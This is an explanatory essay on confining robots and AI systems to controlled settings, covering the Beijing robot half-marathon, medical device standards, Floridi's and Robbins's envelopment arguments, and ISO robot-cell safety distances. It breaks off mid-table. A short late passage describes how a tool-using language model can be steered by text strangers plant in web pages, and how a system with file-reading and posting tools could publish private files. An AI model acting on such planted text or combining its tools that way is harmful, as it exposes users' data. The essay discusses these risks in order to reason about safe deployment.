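# Confining AI systems and robots to controlled settings, and what the boundary leaves out

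## What it means to confine a machine, and what its essential performance is

Engineers seldom release a new robot or AI system straight into the place where it will work. They fence off an industrial arm, keep a driverless car to roads they have mapped, run an AI program on a computer with no route to the internet, or let a few customers try a product while a regulator watches. Each arrangement confines the machine within a boundary, made up of the walls, software permissions and procedures that limit what it can sense, do and encounter. Confinement keeps a fault from hurting people and lets the builders see how the machine behaves before the public encounters it. People who build, test and regulate such machines disagree about how much a good record inside the boundary should count once the machine leaves it.

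On 19 April 2026, a humanoid robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone maker Honor, finished Beijing's E-Town half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of about 25 kilometres an hour. The men's world record, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon the month before, was 57:20, according to ECNS's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). At the first E-Town race, in 2025, the fastest robot took two hours and forty minutes, and only six robots finished.

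Lightning had a lot of help. In *AI robots can go rogue*, the Oxford AI safety researcher Fazl Barez (2026) pointed out that it followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, with a support crew behind it in case something broke. According to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), organisers released the robots one at a time, 30 seconds apart, and a judge in a golf cart followed each one to log rule violations, battery swaps and penalty times. In the final sprint Lightning hit a barricade and fell, and it crossed the line only after "adjustments by staff" (ECNS, *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon*, 2026). Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) credits the robot with working out the race path itself. This is slightly at odds with Barez's description of a pre-mapped track, though a robot can carry a map of the course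 and still choose its own steps along it.

Lightning's time reflects other people's work as well as the robot's own performance. The legs, motors and cooling system belonged to the robot, but whoever made the map supplied some of its knowledge of the road, the organisers kept pedestrians out of its way, and the staff got it going again after the fall. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, but made no adjustment for these other kinds of help. Another Honor robot, under remote control, crossed the line first in 48:19. The coefficient raised its time to just under 58 minutes, which put it behind both Lightning and Kiplimo. A spokesman for the Chinese Institute of Electronics told ECNS that the coefficient was there to encourage work on autonomous navigation, so it shouldn't be read as an estimate of what the operator contributed.

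It is fair to count the separate course against the robot, even though human runners also had a course to themselves and nobody marks down their times for it. A person who can run a half-marathon has been walking through crowds since childhood, so that skill needn't be tested in a race. We can't assume that a humanoid robot has such ordinary skills just because it can run a half-marathon.

### Four kinds of boundary

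The race had a physical boundary, with the robots and 12,000 people running on parallel tracks to avoid collisions (The Express Tribune, 2026). Factories have used the same idea for decades. If engineers know the path of a robotic arm, they can put a cage or a laser tripwire around it. A physical barrier works even when nobody is paying attention, but a robot can also run into it, as Lightning's fall shows.

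A software boundary limits what a program can read, change or connect to. For example, an AI agent might be able to edit files in one folder but have no network access. In the technical sense, a "sandbox" is an environment where a system runs with restricted access to everything outside it, often for testing. The strength of the restriction depends on whoever set the permissions, and a mistake in them, unlike a gap in a fence, may be invisible from the outside.

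Procedural boundaries consist of things people do. The judge in the golf cart is one example, and a rule that a technician must stand by an emergency stop would be another. Their attraction is that they are easy to adapt to circumstances, but they last only as long as people follow them.

Finally, a boundary can be legal, as when a regulator lets a company try a product under supervision and within agreed limits (a "regulatory sandbox"). This gives the people responsible a reason to keep the machine within those limits, since they could lose their permission, but it doesn't physically restrain the machine.

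Most real boundaries mix these kinds. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a warehouse robot on a test stand, where a guarded work area and a separated computer network together form the boundary and a safety relay trips if the gripper presses too hard. They also complain, with reason, that researchers use "sandbox" for restricted programs, simulators, virtual copies of physical equipment and supervised trials. A reviewer who hears only that a system "passed in the sandbox" therefore learns very little about how it was tested.

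### Essential performance

Knowing which of a machine's abilities matter for safety helps us decide what a boundary leaves out. Medical engineering calls these abilities "essential performance." The term is used in IEC 60601-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general safety standard for medical electrical equipment.

The standard separates essential performance from "basic safety", which means freedom from unacceptable risk caused directly by physical hazards such as electric shock, an overheating battery or a fast-moving part. Essential performance is the performance of a clinical function, other than one related to basic safety, where "loss or degradation beyond the limits specified by the manufacturer" leads to an unacceptable risk. For example, a heart-lung machine can have basic safety, but the patient may still die if its pump stops delivering blood at the rate the surgeon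 has set.

The IEC was late to adopt this distinction. It first planned to write separate standards for safety and performance, as it had for household appliances, where mandatory rules cover safety and performance is left to the market. *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) recalls a remark from that tradition, that whether an electric kettle can boil water has no bearing on whether it is safe to use. Medical equipment did not fit this approach, because a device that delivers the wrong dose or displays the wrong reading does harm by performing badly. In the third edition, published in 2005, the committee broadened its concept of safety to include performance and changed the standard's title to match.

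In 2021 the IEC clarified how a manufacturer should identify the essential performance of a device. The manufacturer lists the device's clinical functions and sets limits for each, somewhere between full function and total loss, both for normal operation and for when a single part has failed. It then assesses the risk if performance falls outside those limits. If that risk is unacceptable, the performance is essential, and the manufacturer must control the risk and decide how to verify that the controls work. Johner Institute's *Essential Performance in Medical Devices*, a consultancy's guide, applies this to an automatic defibrillator. The function is to recognise a heart rhythm that needs a shock, and the limits are rates of correct detection on reference recordings. Outside those limits, the device may withhold a shock from someone who needs it or shock someone who does not, and both risks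 are unacceptable.

According to the same guide, some surgical devices, such as skin lasers, often have no essential performance, because the surgeon can see the result and correct it, and even a complete failure is often not critical. If this is right, it matters for confinement, because whether a function is essential depends partly on who is with the machine. Removing the surgeon would then change which functions are essential, even if the device stayed the same.

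Applying the term "essential performance" to humanoid robots, cars or AI agents extends it beyond IEC 60601-1, which covers only medical electrical equipment and excludes most laboratory diagnostic equipment. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, suggests that the same thinking could apply to light barriers and interlocks, which stop a machine when someone comes too close, but this suggestion is not a standard. In this wider sense, essential performance means any function whose loss or decline beyond stated limits creates an unacceptable risk.

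On that definition, Lightning's speed is not essential performance, just as boiling water is not for the kettle, because a robot that runs slowly loses the race but hurts nobody. On an ordinary pavement, its essential performance would include noticing a person in its path while running at 25 kilometres an hour and stopping or steering away in time. The race hardly tested this because it used separate lanes.

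The extension is weaker for general-purpose robots. A defibrillator has a stated purpose, so its manufacturer can list all its functions, but a general-purpose robot may have no complete list. Barez argues that robots running on foundation models (large AI models with broad training, of the kind behind chatbots) make up their plans on the spot, and that no factory test can predict what one will do with an object it has never encountered. The concept is still useful for such robots, because one can say that avoiding people is essential without knowing what else is. But a claim to have identified *all* of a general-purpose robot's essential performance deserves suspicion.

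### A test that brings the surroundings in

Medical engineers also test whether a device maintains its essential performance where it is used. A companion standard, IEC 60601-1-2, covers electromagnetic disturbances such as radio waves, power surges and static discharge, which can make a device misread a patient or stop working. In *Electromagnetic Compatibility (EMC) of Medical Devices* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it recommends that manufacturers use the standard.

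The manufacturer begins by naming where people will use the device. The FDA distinguishes three kinds of environment: professional healthcare facilities, where medically trained staff are always available; homes and other everyday places; and special environments such as aircraft, heavy industry or the area around an MRI scanner. It groups ambulances with homes, even though ambulances carry professionals, because their electromagnetic conditions are closer to a home's. The chosen environment helps determine how strong a disturbance the device has to withstand.

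Before testing, the manufacturer writes down quantitative, observable criteria for failure that are specific to the device. The criteria can differ between two ventilators with identical hardware if one is for adults and the other for newborns. The tester then sets up the device much as a hospital or household would, with its accessories attached, its wireless link running and, in some cases, a simulated patient. Next, the tester applies the disturbance. The device should keep performing throughout a continuous disturbance, such as a radio signal, but it may take a short time to recover from a brief one, such as a static discharge, if the risk analysis allows it.

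Engineers can therefore treat a device's dependence on its surroundings as an ordinary engineering quantity, with levels, limits and a result. When the FDA issued the guidance, however, the standards it recognised did not adequately cover several common sources of electromagnetic disturbance, including 5G phones, metal detectors and wireless chargers. This was partly because the standards left out some frequency bands and partly because new technology spread faster than committees could revise the text. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to consider these sources separately and to state on the label which environments suit the device. Electromagnetic disturbance is also a comparatively easy part of the surroundings to test, since a laboratory can generate a radio signal at a chosen strength and repeat it, but cannot reproduce a crowd in the same way.

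### Three questions inside one word

When someone reports that a machine has been through "sandboxing", the word may be answering any of three questions, and people slide between them.

One question about a confined machine is containment, or whether harm stays inside. The answer depends mainly on the boundary. A strong enough cage will hold a dangerous robot as well as a well-behaved one, so a perfect containment record may give no evidence of which one is inside.

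Transfer is the question of whether a machine's behaviour inside the boundary predicts its behaviour outside. The answer depends on the behaviour. PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that Du Xiaodi, an engineer at Honor, expects the structural reliability and liquid cooling from the race to find a use in industry. That seems reasonable, since joints overheat and wear out in a factory for much the same reasons as on a road. The race is much weaker evidence that the robot could run an errand through a busy street. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University quoted in Smithsonian magazine, took the result mainly as evidence about Chinese hardware manufacturing, and thought it much less obvious how the ability to run would lead to productive work.

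The remaining question is whether the machine's safety depends on things the boundary removes. This is easy to confuse with transfer, but an example from Barez shows the difference. Suppose a robot pours boiling water from a kettle. The tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so the behaviour can transfer perfectly and still be unsafe. The robot would pass every test in a kitchen with no children in it.

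Testing a machine without people can also make it look more dangerous than it is in use. A surgeon using a laser, for example, catches errors that the device alone would not. A trial that leaves people out may therefore overstate or understate the danger.

Four views of confinement give these questions different weight. Supporters of "envelopment" hold that designers should arrange a limited machine's surroundings so that it succeeds and does no harm. Many safety engineers, including those who write standards for robot cells and for the road conditions in which automated cars may drive, hold that they can specify, build and check a boundary. Others think that safe performance is a property of the machine and its situation together, so examining the machine alone could not reveal it. Singh and colleagues argue that confinement yields evidence, but that this evidence supports a claim about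 the outside world only as far as someone has checked the assumptions connecting the evidence to the claim.

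## The view that surroundings should be fitted to the machine

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information and technology, borrowed the word to argue that machines succeed mostly because people have arranged the world around the machines' limits. His usual example is the dishwasher. A dishwasher can't recognise a plate or hold a sponge, but it gets the dishes clean because its makers enclosed the work in a box where spraying hot water is enough. Floridi (2011) observed in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* that the buyer gets the robot and its envelope together. Car makers do something similar on a larger scale. In the Financial Times, Floridi pointed out that they construct an artificial environment around industrial robots rather than letting them loose in the world to build cars.

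Floridi's argument depends on separating two aims of AI research. Engineers try to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour by whatever means work, while cognitive scientists try to produce intelligence itself. In 2011 he thought that the engineers had done astoundingly well and the cognitive scientists had got almost nowhere. If so, something other than intelligence had to explain why machines were managing more and more tasks. His explanation was that their surroundings had come to suit them. Drones and driverless vehicles had less trouble getting about because their surroundings had become easier for machines of limited ability to move through.

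Floridi later added an account of which activities suit machines best. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens an online discussion of his 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Massimo Durante explains the idea by comparing chess with football. The rules of chess specify every move a player can make, so completely that a cork can replace a lost knight, whereas the rules of football only forbid some of the things players might do with a ball. A program can therefore learn chess from games it plays against itself, as AlphaZero did, but nobody can generate all of football from its rulebook. Floridi expects designers to make more activities resemble chess, replacing tasks that demand skill with tasks that demand heavy computation.

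The theory risks becoming true by definition, since every successful machine succeeds in some surroundings. To be testable, it has to mean that changes in the surroundings explain a machine's gains better than changes in the machine do. This is plainly true of the dishwasher but less clear for driverless vehicles, whose sensors and software were improving at the same time. Floridi, writing an editorial for a journal's special issue, did not try to estimate how much each change contributed.

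### Adapting to the machine

Floridi recommends envelopment but also warns that machines may shape people's surroundings so thoroughly that people have to adjust to them, because that is the best or only way to make things work. People make a small adjustment of this kind when they give up wooden-handled knives because the dishwasher ruins them. Elsewhere, Floridi compares it to older forms of lock-in. Trains needed railroads and coal, cars needed petrol stations, and each addition made it harder to do without the rest.

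An environment can be heavily enveloped before anyone decides that it should be. Floridi, in *Enveloping the World*, gives the example of financial markets, where machines can read all the relevant data and programs can decide and act in fractions of a second. He thinks that people who notice the process early can reject the worst adjustments and knowingly accept others, perhaps temporarily, until someone produces a better design. In the Syndicate discussion, Alessandro Blasimme identifies the underlying moral question as whether the world is being rearranged for people's benefit or whether people are part of what is being rearranged. Floridi agrees that this is the right question and puts his hopes in better design.

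The foreword to *Reengineering Humanity* (2018) raises the related worry that people will come to see themselves as instruments to be engineered and optimised. This goes further than Floridi's warning, because someone can resent having to rearrange the kitchen for a robot without changing their view of what a person is.

These burdens are easy to miss in a safety record. If a delivery robot never hits anyone because the city has banned pedestrians from its route, the record is accurate, but it doesn't show that pedestrians have lost the use of that route.

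### Counting disturbances

The law of requisite variety explains why fitting the surroundings to a machine works. Under this law, a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances it must counter. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), set out the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

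*Ashby Ch 11 — Requisite Variety*, a retelling of Ashby's chapter, shows why with a small game. Its version has three disturbances (the rows) and three responses (the columns). The disturbance comes first, the controller sees it and picks a response, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
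| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose only outcome *a* is safe. A controller with all three responses can always reach it, by answering disturbance 1 with β, disturbance 2 with α and disturbance 3 with γ. If we take γ away, it can still deal with the first two disturbances, but disturbance 3 now leads to *c* or *b* whatever the controller does, so better judgement won't help.

We can repair this either by building a better machine, with γ restored, or by preventing disturbance 3, which is what an envelope does. Inside an envelope that keeps out disturbance 3, two responses are enough. If the envelope also keeps out disturbance 2, the machine can give response β every time without detecting which disturbance occurred, which is roughly how a dishwasher works.

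Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law's general form as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the responses, and V(E) the variety left in whatever we are trying to keep steady. K is buffering, which is anything that passively absorbs differences, such as a rack that holds large and small plates equally well. Variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so three disturbances have about 1.58 bits and two responses have 1 bit. Without buffering, at least 0.58 bits of variation must reach the outcome. Fencing off one disturbance lowers V(D) to 1 bit and the minimum to zero.

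Factories fit the surroundings to the robot by painting stripes on areas of the floor that nobody enters while it is working. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) explains these areas as a way to reduce the number of situations the robot may face to the number it can handle.

The law is less strict than it sounds, because it assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes. This is always true in Ashby's grid, where no letter appears twice in a column, but in practice a robot arm that stops may deal equally well with a child, a dog and a falling box. A response that is safe against almost every disturbance is very useful, and designers of slow or stationary machines often have one. Designers of aircraft don't, and stopping dead on a motorway doesn't make a car safe.

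The law also sets only a minimum number of responses, and a machine that meets it may still choose the wrong one. To apply the law, someone must first list the disturbances, which is easy for a grid with three rows and very hard for a street.

### From successful machines to acceptable ones

Floridi used envelopment to describe when machines succeed, but the philosopher Scott Robbins argued in *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019) that it describes when they are acceptable.

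Robbins was responding to the demand that AI systems explain their decisions. He agrees that a person who is refused a loan deserves reasons. But some systems are useful because they don't work through reasons that a human could put into words. If a program detects malignant moles better than dermatologists do, he sees no sense in rejecting it because its method can't be explained. Instead, he thinks we need to know enough about a machine to put it in the right place. He imagines a machine about which we know only that it has rotating blades and swinging hammers. We don't know how it decides what to do, but we can tell that it belongs only in a protected arena, fighting other robots on a television show.

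The step from "successful" to "acceptable" needs an argument, since a machine can fail without hurting anyone, like a kettle that doesn't boil, or do its job well while injuring bystanders. Robbins concedes that an enveloped machine may be "spectacularly bad" at its function. He argues for the step by considering why a machine might lack an envelope. Either we don't know enough about the machine to build one, and so can't prevent harm, or we know the machine will do harm where we are putting it but find an envelope too expensive or impractical. He puts digital assistants in the first group and driverless cars in the second, and thinks regulators should accept neither.

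This argument skips a step in the second case. People accept many harmful things because the alternative does more harm, and human drivers are an obvious alternative to driverless cars. Robbins considers a version of this point. He imagines a robot that decides the order in which emergency patients see a doctor, and he allows that it might do less harm than human staff. But he replies that we could hardly establish this in advance, because the robot could meet so many different situations. The disagreement is therefore about whether experience can substitute for a list of possible inputs. Robbins judged driverless cars on the basis of two deaths in 2018, and the crash records since then are better evidence.

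### Five things to know

To build an envelope, Robbins says, we need to know a machine's training data, its inputs, its functions, its outputs and its boundaries.

Training data matters because two programs with identical code can behave very differently after learning from different examples. Skin-cancer programs learned mostly from pictures of fair skin, and they do badly on darker skin. A clinic that knows this can test the program on its own patients first, or use it only for patients on whom it works well. But knowing about the data doesn't always lead to an envelope. If the data behind a predictive policing program is biased against Black Americans, Robbins wants the police to stop using the program and the developers to correct the data if they can.

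Robbins uses "boundaries" to mean the situations, physical or virtual, that a machine can be expected to encounter. A robot vacuum cleaner works on one floor of a home, and its owner can pick up anything that might cause trouble before it starts. A robot that guides blind people through a city has no such limits, and nobody could check the whole city beforehand. The boundaries determine which inputs are possible. He defines an input as the combination of everything the sensors and data feeds deliver at a given moment, so a machine with many sensors can receive an endless number of different inputs even if each sensor is simple.

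Function and output are also easy to confuse. The function of a driverless car is to get from one place to another, while its outputs are its individual turns, swerves and braking. A badly stated function can allow outputs that nobody wanted. If the developers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had defined its function as not letting the opponent win, knocking over the board would have counted as success.

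Robbins's main contrast is between AlphaGo and the driverless car. He proposes that if a machine may meet situations nobody has foreseen, its outputs must be such that this doesn't matter. AlphaGo passes this test easily because it could only make legal moves in Go, even if someone connected it to security cameras all over the world. The driverless car fails because its input is whatever happens on almost any road in any weather, and its outputs can kill people.

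This rule is more useful than the demand for five kinds of knowledge, because it tells a designer what to do when one of them is missing. But it depends on outputs staying harmless once they reach people. Robbins praises a program that listens to emergency calls and tells the operator whether the caller's voice suggests a cardiac arrest. He argues that its worst mistake, missing a cardiac arrest, leaves the caller no worse off than if the program did not exist. That is true only if the operator listens as carefully as before, and Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2025) note in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* that even explanations do not necessarily keep experts from relying too heavily on a system.

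### What an envelope for cars would cost

Robbins describes what it would take to envelop driverless cars properly. Road signs and lane markings would send out signals, so that the cars could detect them even when mud or fog hid them from a camera. Pedestrians and cyclists would have to keep off the road, and so would human drivers, who are unpredictable. The cars could not leave the enveloped zone.

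Robbins acknowledges that fitting surroundings to machines has drawbacks. People who couldn't afford a driverless car might be left with crumbling roads while the money went into new ones. If machines came to depend on sensors implanted in people, they couldn't detect anyone who refused an implant for the sake of privacy. An envelope can therefore be unethical in itself, and Robbins wants developers to say what envelope a machine will need before they release it, so that everyone else can object if they think it isn't worth it. This gives a procedure for acting on Floridi's warning, although Robbins doesn't say who would make the decision.

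An obvious objection is that such demands would stifle innovation. Robbins mentions Elon Musk's remark that people who oppose autonomous cars are "killing people", on the grounds that the technology will save lives in the long run. He replies that his requirement would have stopped Tesla from offering its Autopilot feature, but would still leave plenty of room for innovation in AI. He says the successful systems of the time were already enveloped, and lists AlphaGo, spam filters, fraud detection and programs that read X-rays. We can also measure how well such systems work, because a clear function gives us a standard for judging success.

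That reply was fair in 2019, but it shows only that many valuable systems fitted inside envelopes. People who complain about stifled innovation are usually thinking of the systems that don't fit.

### A wooden animal in Copenhagen

Robbins worked from thought experiments and news stories, while Asatiani and colleagues studied whether an organisation could do this in practice at the Danish Business Authority, a government agency with about 700 staff. The agency keeps a register of about 809,000 companies and checks about 292,000 annual statements a year for mistakes and signs of fraud. It set up its own machine-learning lab in 2017.

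Between August 2018 and October 2020, the researchers interviewed staff, including everyone who worked in the lab, and covered eight projects. One of them kept field diaries from September 2017, first as a consultant to the agency and later as a doctoral student whose post the agency half funded. They also checked the agency's code repository to see which model each project used. They had not set out to study envelopment, and adopted Robbins's categories after two rounds of coding the interviews, when they saw that the categories fitted what staff described. The agency had not taken its practices from the philosophers either.

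One project used a neural network to check whether founders had signed the document that establishes their company. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, the network classified the picture as a signed document. The developers had trained it only on scans and photographs of black-and-white documents. It returns probabilities for a handwritten signature, a digital signature and a missing signature, but has no output for images that aren't documents. In Ashby's terms, the toy was a disturbance for which the machine had no correct response.

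The agency put a filter in front of the network to reject any picture that isn't of a paper document, though it could have tried to teach the network a fourth answer instead. This is a very pure form of envelopment, since the filter changes what can reach the network and leaves the network itself unchanged. But the filter has to tell documents from everything else, and it can make mistakes too. The lab also learned of the problem only because someone thought of showing the network a toy.

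The agency made a similar choice about training. It refused to use models that keep learning from the data they process, because staff could not then be sure what a model had learned. Models there stay fixed until the lab retrains them together with the case workers, the officials who handle the companies' files. A fixed model goes out of date, however. One case worker recalled that bakeries had once committed a lot of fraud, but looking for them no longer made sense because the fraudsters had moved on to flowers or computers. A model that learned in use might have adapted sooner, but it might equally have learned something worse, and a public authority has good reason to prefer mistakes it can trace.

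The last boundary is a case worker, who checks every decision that a customer-facing model suggests. For some models, the case worker can also change the threshold at which the model raises a flag, or mute it. The agency does this for a legal reason. When it dissolves a company, it may have to defend the decision in court, and because a human made the decision, the agency only has to present that person's reasons. The arrangement works very well for signatures, since an official can see whether anyone has signed the page. This is why the lab felt free to use a neural network that nobody could explain.

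Other projects at the agency estimate the probability that a new company is a front for fraud, or that an auditor's statement hides a violation. Nobody can confirm either at a glance. The lab passes hard cases to the case workers, who know the field, but they then have to investigate with the model's estimate already on the screen. Human review is therefore most effective as a boundary on tasks where the model's output is easiest to check.

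The study is good evidence that a careful organisation can use opaque models this way, but weaker evidence of how well it works. Asatiani and colleagues chose an agency that already cared about explaining its decisions. They report what staff said and did but did not count errors before and after the filter, and they acknowledge that they could not follow the long-term effects. They also found no discussion of limits on function, probably because Danish law had already fixed the purpose of every system. A private company would have to set its own limits. The researchers advise managers to look hard for a model that people can interpret before they resort to envelopment with an opaque one.

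### Machines that take almost any input

Robbins openly left out general AI. Such a machine would perform many tasks, produce many kinds of output and accept unlimited inputs, so nobody could have the knowledge he requires. He was not concerned by this because he thought such machines were "not even on the horizon", and he compared discussing their ethics to discussing whether it is right to eat unicorns.

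OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It is debatable whether general-purpose models of this kind count as general AI, but they have the features that Robbins thought would make a machine impossible to envelop. The same model can answer legal questions, write software and describe photographs. Developers can also connect it to tools that let it send email, run programs or place orders.

Robbins's five questions get poor answers for a language model. The training data is so vast that describing it hardly helps anyone tell which requests fall outside it. The inputs include whatever a user types and, if the model can read web pages or messages, whatever strangers have written there. The function is to help. Robbins had already complained about a function this broad in the case of Amazon's Echo speaker, which was sold with the slogan "just ask". In 2018 an Echo recorded a couple's private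 conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. (Asatiani and colleagues cite the Echo as a device with a narrow set of functions, which is nearly the opposite of what Robbins says about it.) The outputs are whatever the model's tools allow. Even without tools, the model's text can do more harm than a move in Go, because people act on what they read.

General-purpose models also weaken Floridi's explanation of success. He could fairly reply that they depend on decades of digitisation, which made an enormous amount of human writing machine-readable, but a model can summarise a badly photographed letter without anyone rearranging the office first. In Ashby's terms, developers have raised the variety of the responses instead of lowering the variety of the disturbances. When machines worked only inside envelopes, if a machine worked well, someone had probably thought carefully about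 its surroundings. That inference is no longer safe, which makes Robbins's question about acceptability more pressing, although his claim that successful machines are already enveloped is becoming less true.

His rule about outputs holds up better than the rest. We can limit what a system puts out even when we can't limit what goes in. A bank could use a general-purpose model only to sort letters into complaints and other correspondence, and discard any answer except those two labels. The model could still write poetry, but none of it would reach anyone. Confining an agent to a single folder is a looser form of the same restriction. The drawback is that customers often pay for a general-purpose model because it is general, and each restriction takes away some of that generality.

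This makes it important to decide exactly what we are enveloping, a difficulty Robbins raised about cars. A driverless car contains many programs, and some look well bounded on their own, such as one that counts the passengers from a picture of the cabin. Robbins answers that we should judge the car as a whole, because the people inside and around it experience its turns and braking. Each component also needs its own envelope, and the user of a component is the car maker.

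For general-purpose models, his answer means that we should judge the deployed system, including its tools and permissions, and not the model alone. The model may then be acceptable as the letter sorter but not when it is connected to a mailbox and a web browser. It also means that approving each part separately is not enough. A tool that reads private files and another that posts to a website may each have a clear function, known inputs and known outputs, but a system that has both can publish the files.

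## The view that a boundary can be specified and engineered

Safety engineers agree that a machine's performance depends on its surroundings, but they think they can deal with this by specifying what it depends on. For each thing the machine relies on, they state a condition, set a limit and add a way to check it while the machine runs. For example, a factory robot might be safe only when nobody is within 1.2 metres of its arm. If a sensor watches that distance and the arm stops when someone comes closer, the engineer doesn't need to know who works in the factory or why they might approach.

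On this view, a claim about safety is conditional. The machine performs within its limits while the stated conditions hold, and if one of them fails, it reaches a safe state before anyone gets hurt. Engineers can usually produce good evidence that a sensor will detect a failed condition and that the machine will stop in time. It is harder to show that they listed the right conditions, and most disputes about this view are about that list.

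### A robot cell, from the fence inwards

Suppose a company wants a robot arm to lift castings off a conveyor. ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers such installations. Part 1 is for robot makers and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that install a robot for a particular job. The integrator works out how far the arm can reach with a casting in its gripper, limits its motion with mechanical stops or software, and puts a fence outside that space. The fence needs no power or sensors, so the integrator mainly has to check that nobody can reach over or through it.

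People have to get in to clear jams and service the arm, so the fence has a gate. When the gate opens, a switch called an interlock signals the controller to stop the arm. Closing the gate must not restart the arm, because someone may still be inside. Someone has to press a separate reset button first, ideally from where they can see the whole cell. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) has a clause on restart and another on preventing people from getting trapped in the safeguarded space, the area that the fences, sensors or safety functions protect.

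A gate is a nuisance if an operator has to load parts every minute, so the integrator may leave an opening and put a light curtain across it, a row of light beams that stops the arm when a hand or body interrupts one. A light curtain can't hold anyone back, so it has to be far enough away that the arm stops before a person reaches it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, S = K × T + C, for this distance. K is the person's speed, which ISO 13855, the standard behind the formula, fixes at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand. T is the time from detection to standstill, and C allows for how far a hand can get through the beams before they detect it. If the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, a walking person covers 0.64 metres in that time, so the curtain must be at least 0.64 metres plus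 C from the arm. The 2024 edition of the standard arranges the allowances differently and never permits less than 100 millimetres, according to the trade site Drives and Controls.

The gate and the light curtain both trigger a "protective stop", whereas the emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and presses the red button. In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, who sits on robot safety committees, lists the default reliability that ISO 10218-2 sets for each. On a scale from *a* to *e*, where *e* is the most reliable, the protective stop needs a *d* and the emergency stop only a *c*. The protective stop has to work every time someone opens the gate. The lower requirement for the emergency stop makes sense if it is a supplement for dangers that the other safeguards miss.

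Ding and colleagues, who work for Siemens, use one of the company's worked examples to show how engineers calculate this reliability for an emergency stop. The button detects the demand, a safety controller evaluates it, and two contactors (heavy switches) cut the power to the motors. The example estimates about 0.9, 5.0 and 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours for these three stages, or 7.4 in total. That is one dangerous failure in roughly 136 million hours, which is too long to observe in a single circuit. Engineers instead derive the rate from data on individual components and from assumptions about how many faults the self-checks catch and how often a single cause disables both contactors. The accuracy of the result depends on these inputs, but a critic can examine and challenge each one.

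### Working inside the cell with the robot

A robot cell doesn't need a fence. Roberta Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that "cell" means only that the installation protects people, and that scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions may do this. She chaired the working group that revised the standard, and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. If people and the robot will share the safeguarded space during a task, the integrator can use three methods, separately or together.

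Under hand-guided control, a person moves the robot arm by holding it or a handle attached to it. The usual safeguard is a switch that the person must keep half pressed, so the arm stops if they let go or clench their hand in fright. The method works because the person holding the handle decides when and where the arm moves, so it gives much less protection to a colleague standing on the other side.

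Power and force limiting allows the robot arm to touch people but keeps the contact too weak to injure them. The arm may push a person's shoulder aside or trap their hand against a table. ISO 10218-2 sets limits for both kinds of contact in 29 regions of the body, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026). It limits pressure as well as force because a sharp edge can injure someone with very little force.

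An integrator can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists the required quantities as the force limit F, the stiffness k of the body part, and the effective masses of the arm and the body part. Compressing a spring until it pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. A collision at speed v supplies ½mv², where m combines the two masses (1/m = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed, v = F/√(km). The speed limit is therefore lower for a heavier arm or a stiffer body part. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that when a job requires higher speeds, it will often be better to keep people and the robot apart.

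Speed and separation monitoring keeps people and robots apart without a fence. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed while both are empty, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field. If the protective field ends at 1.2 metres and the warning field at 2.2 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person stands at 1.7 metres.

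### How far away is far enough

The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. ISO's formula for this distance, which Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out term by term, is:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C has the same purpose as in the light curtain formula. The last two terms allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. The robot's error is usually tiny (*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* puts it at about 0.1 millimetres and ignores it), so most of the uncertainty is in the person's position.

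In this example, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily, so its average speed while braking is 0.5 metres per second. The three allowances add up to 0.30 metres. The table gives the distance for a robot that brakes in 0.3 seconds and for one that takes 0.5 seconds.

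| Part of the distance | Braking takes 0.3 s | Braking takes 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks during reaction and braking | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.25 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
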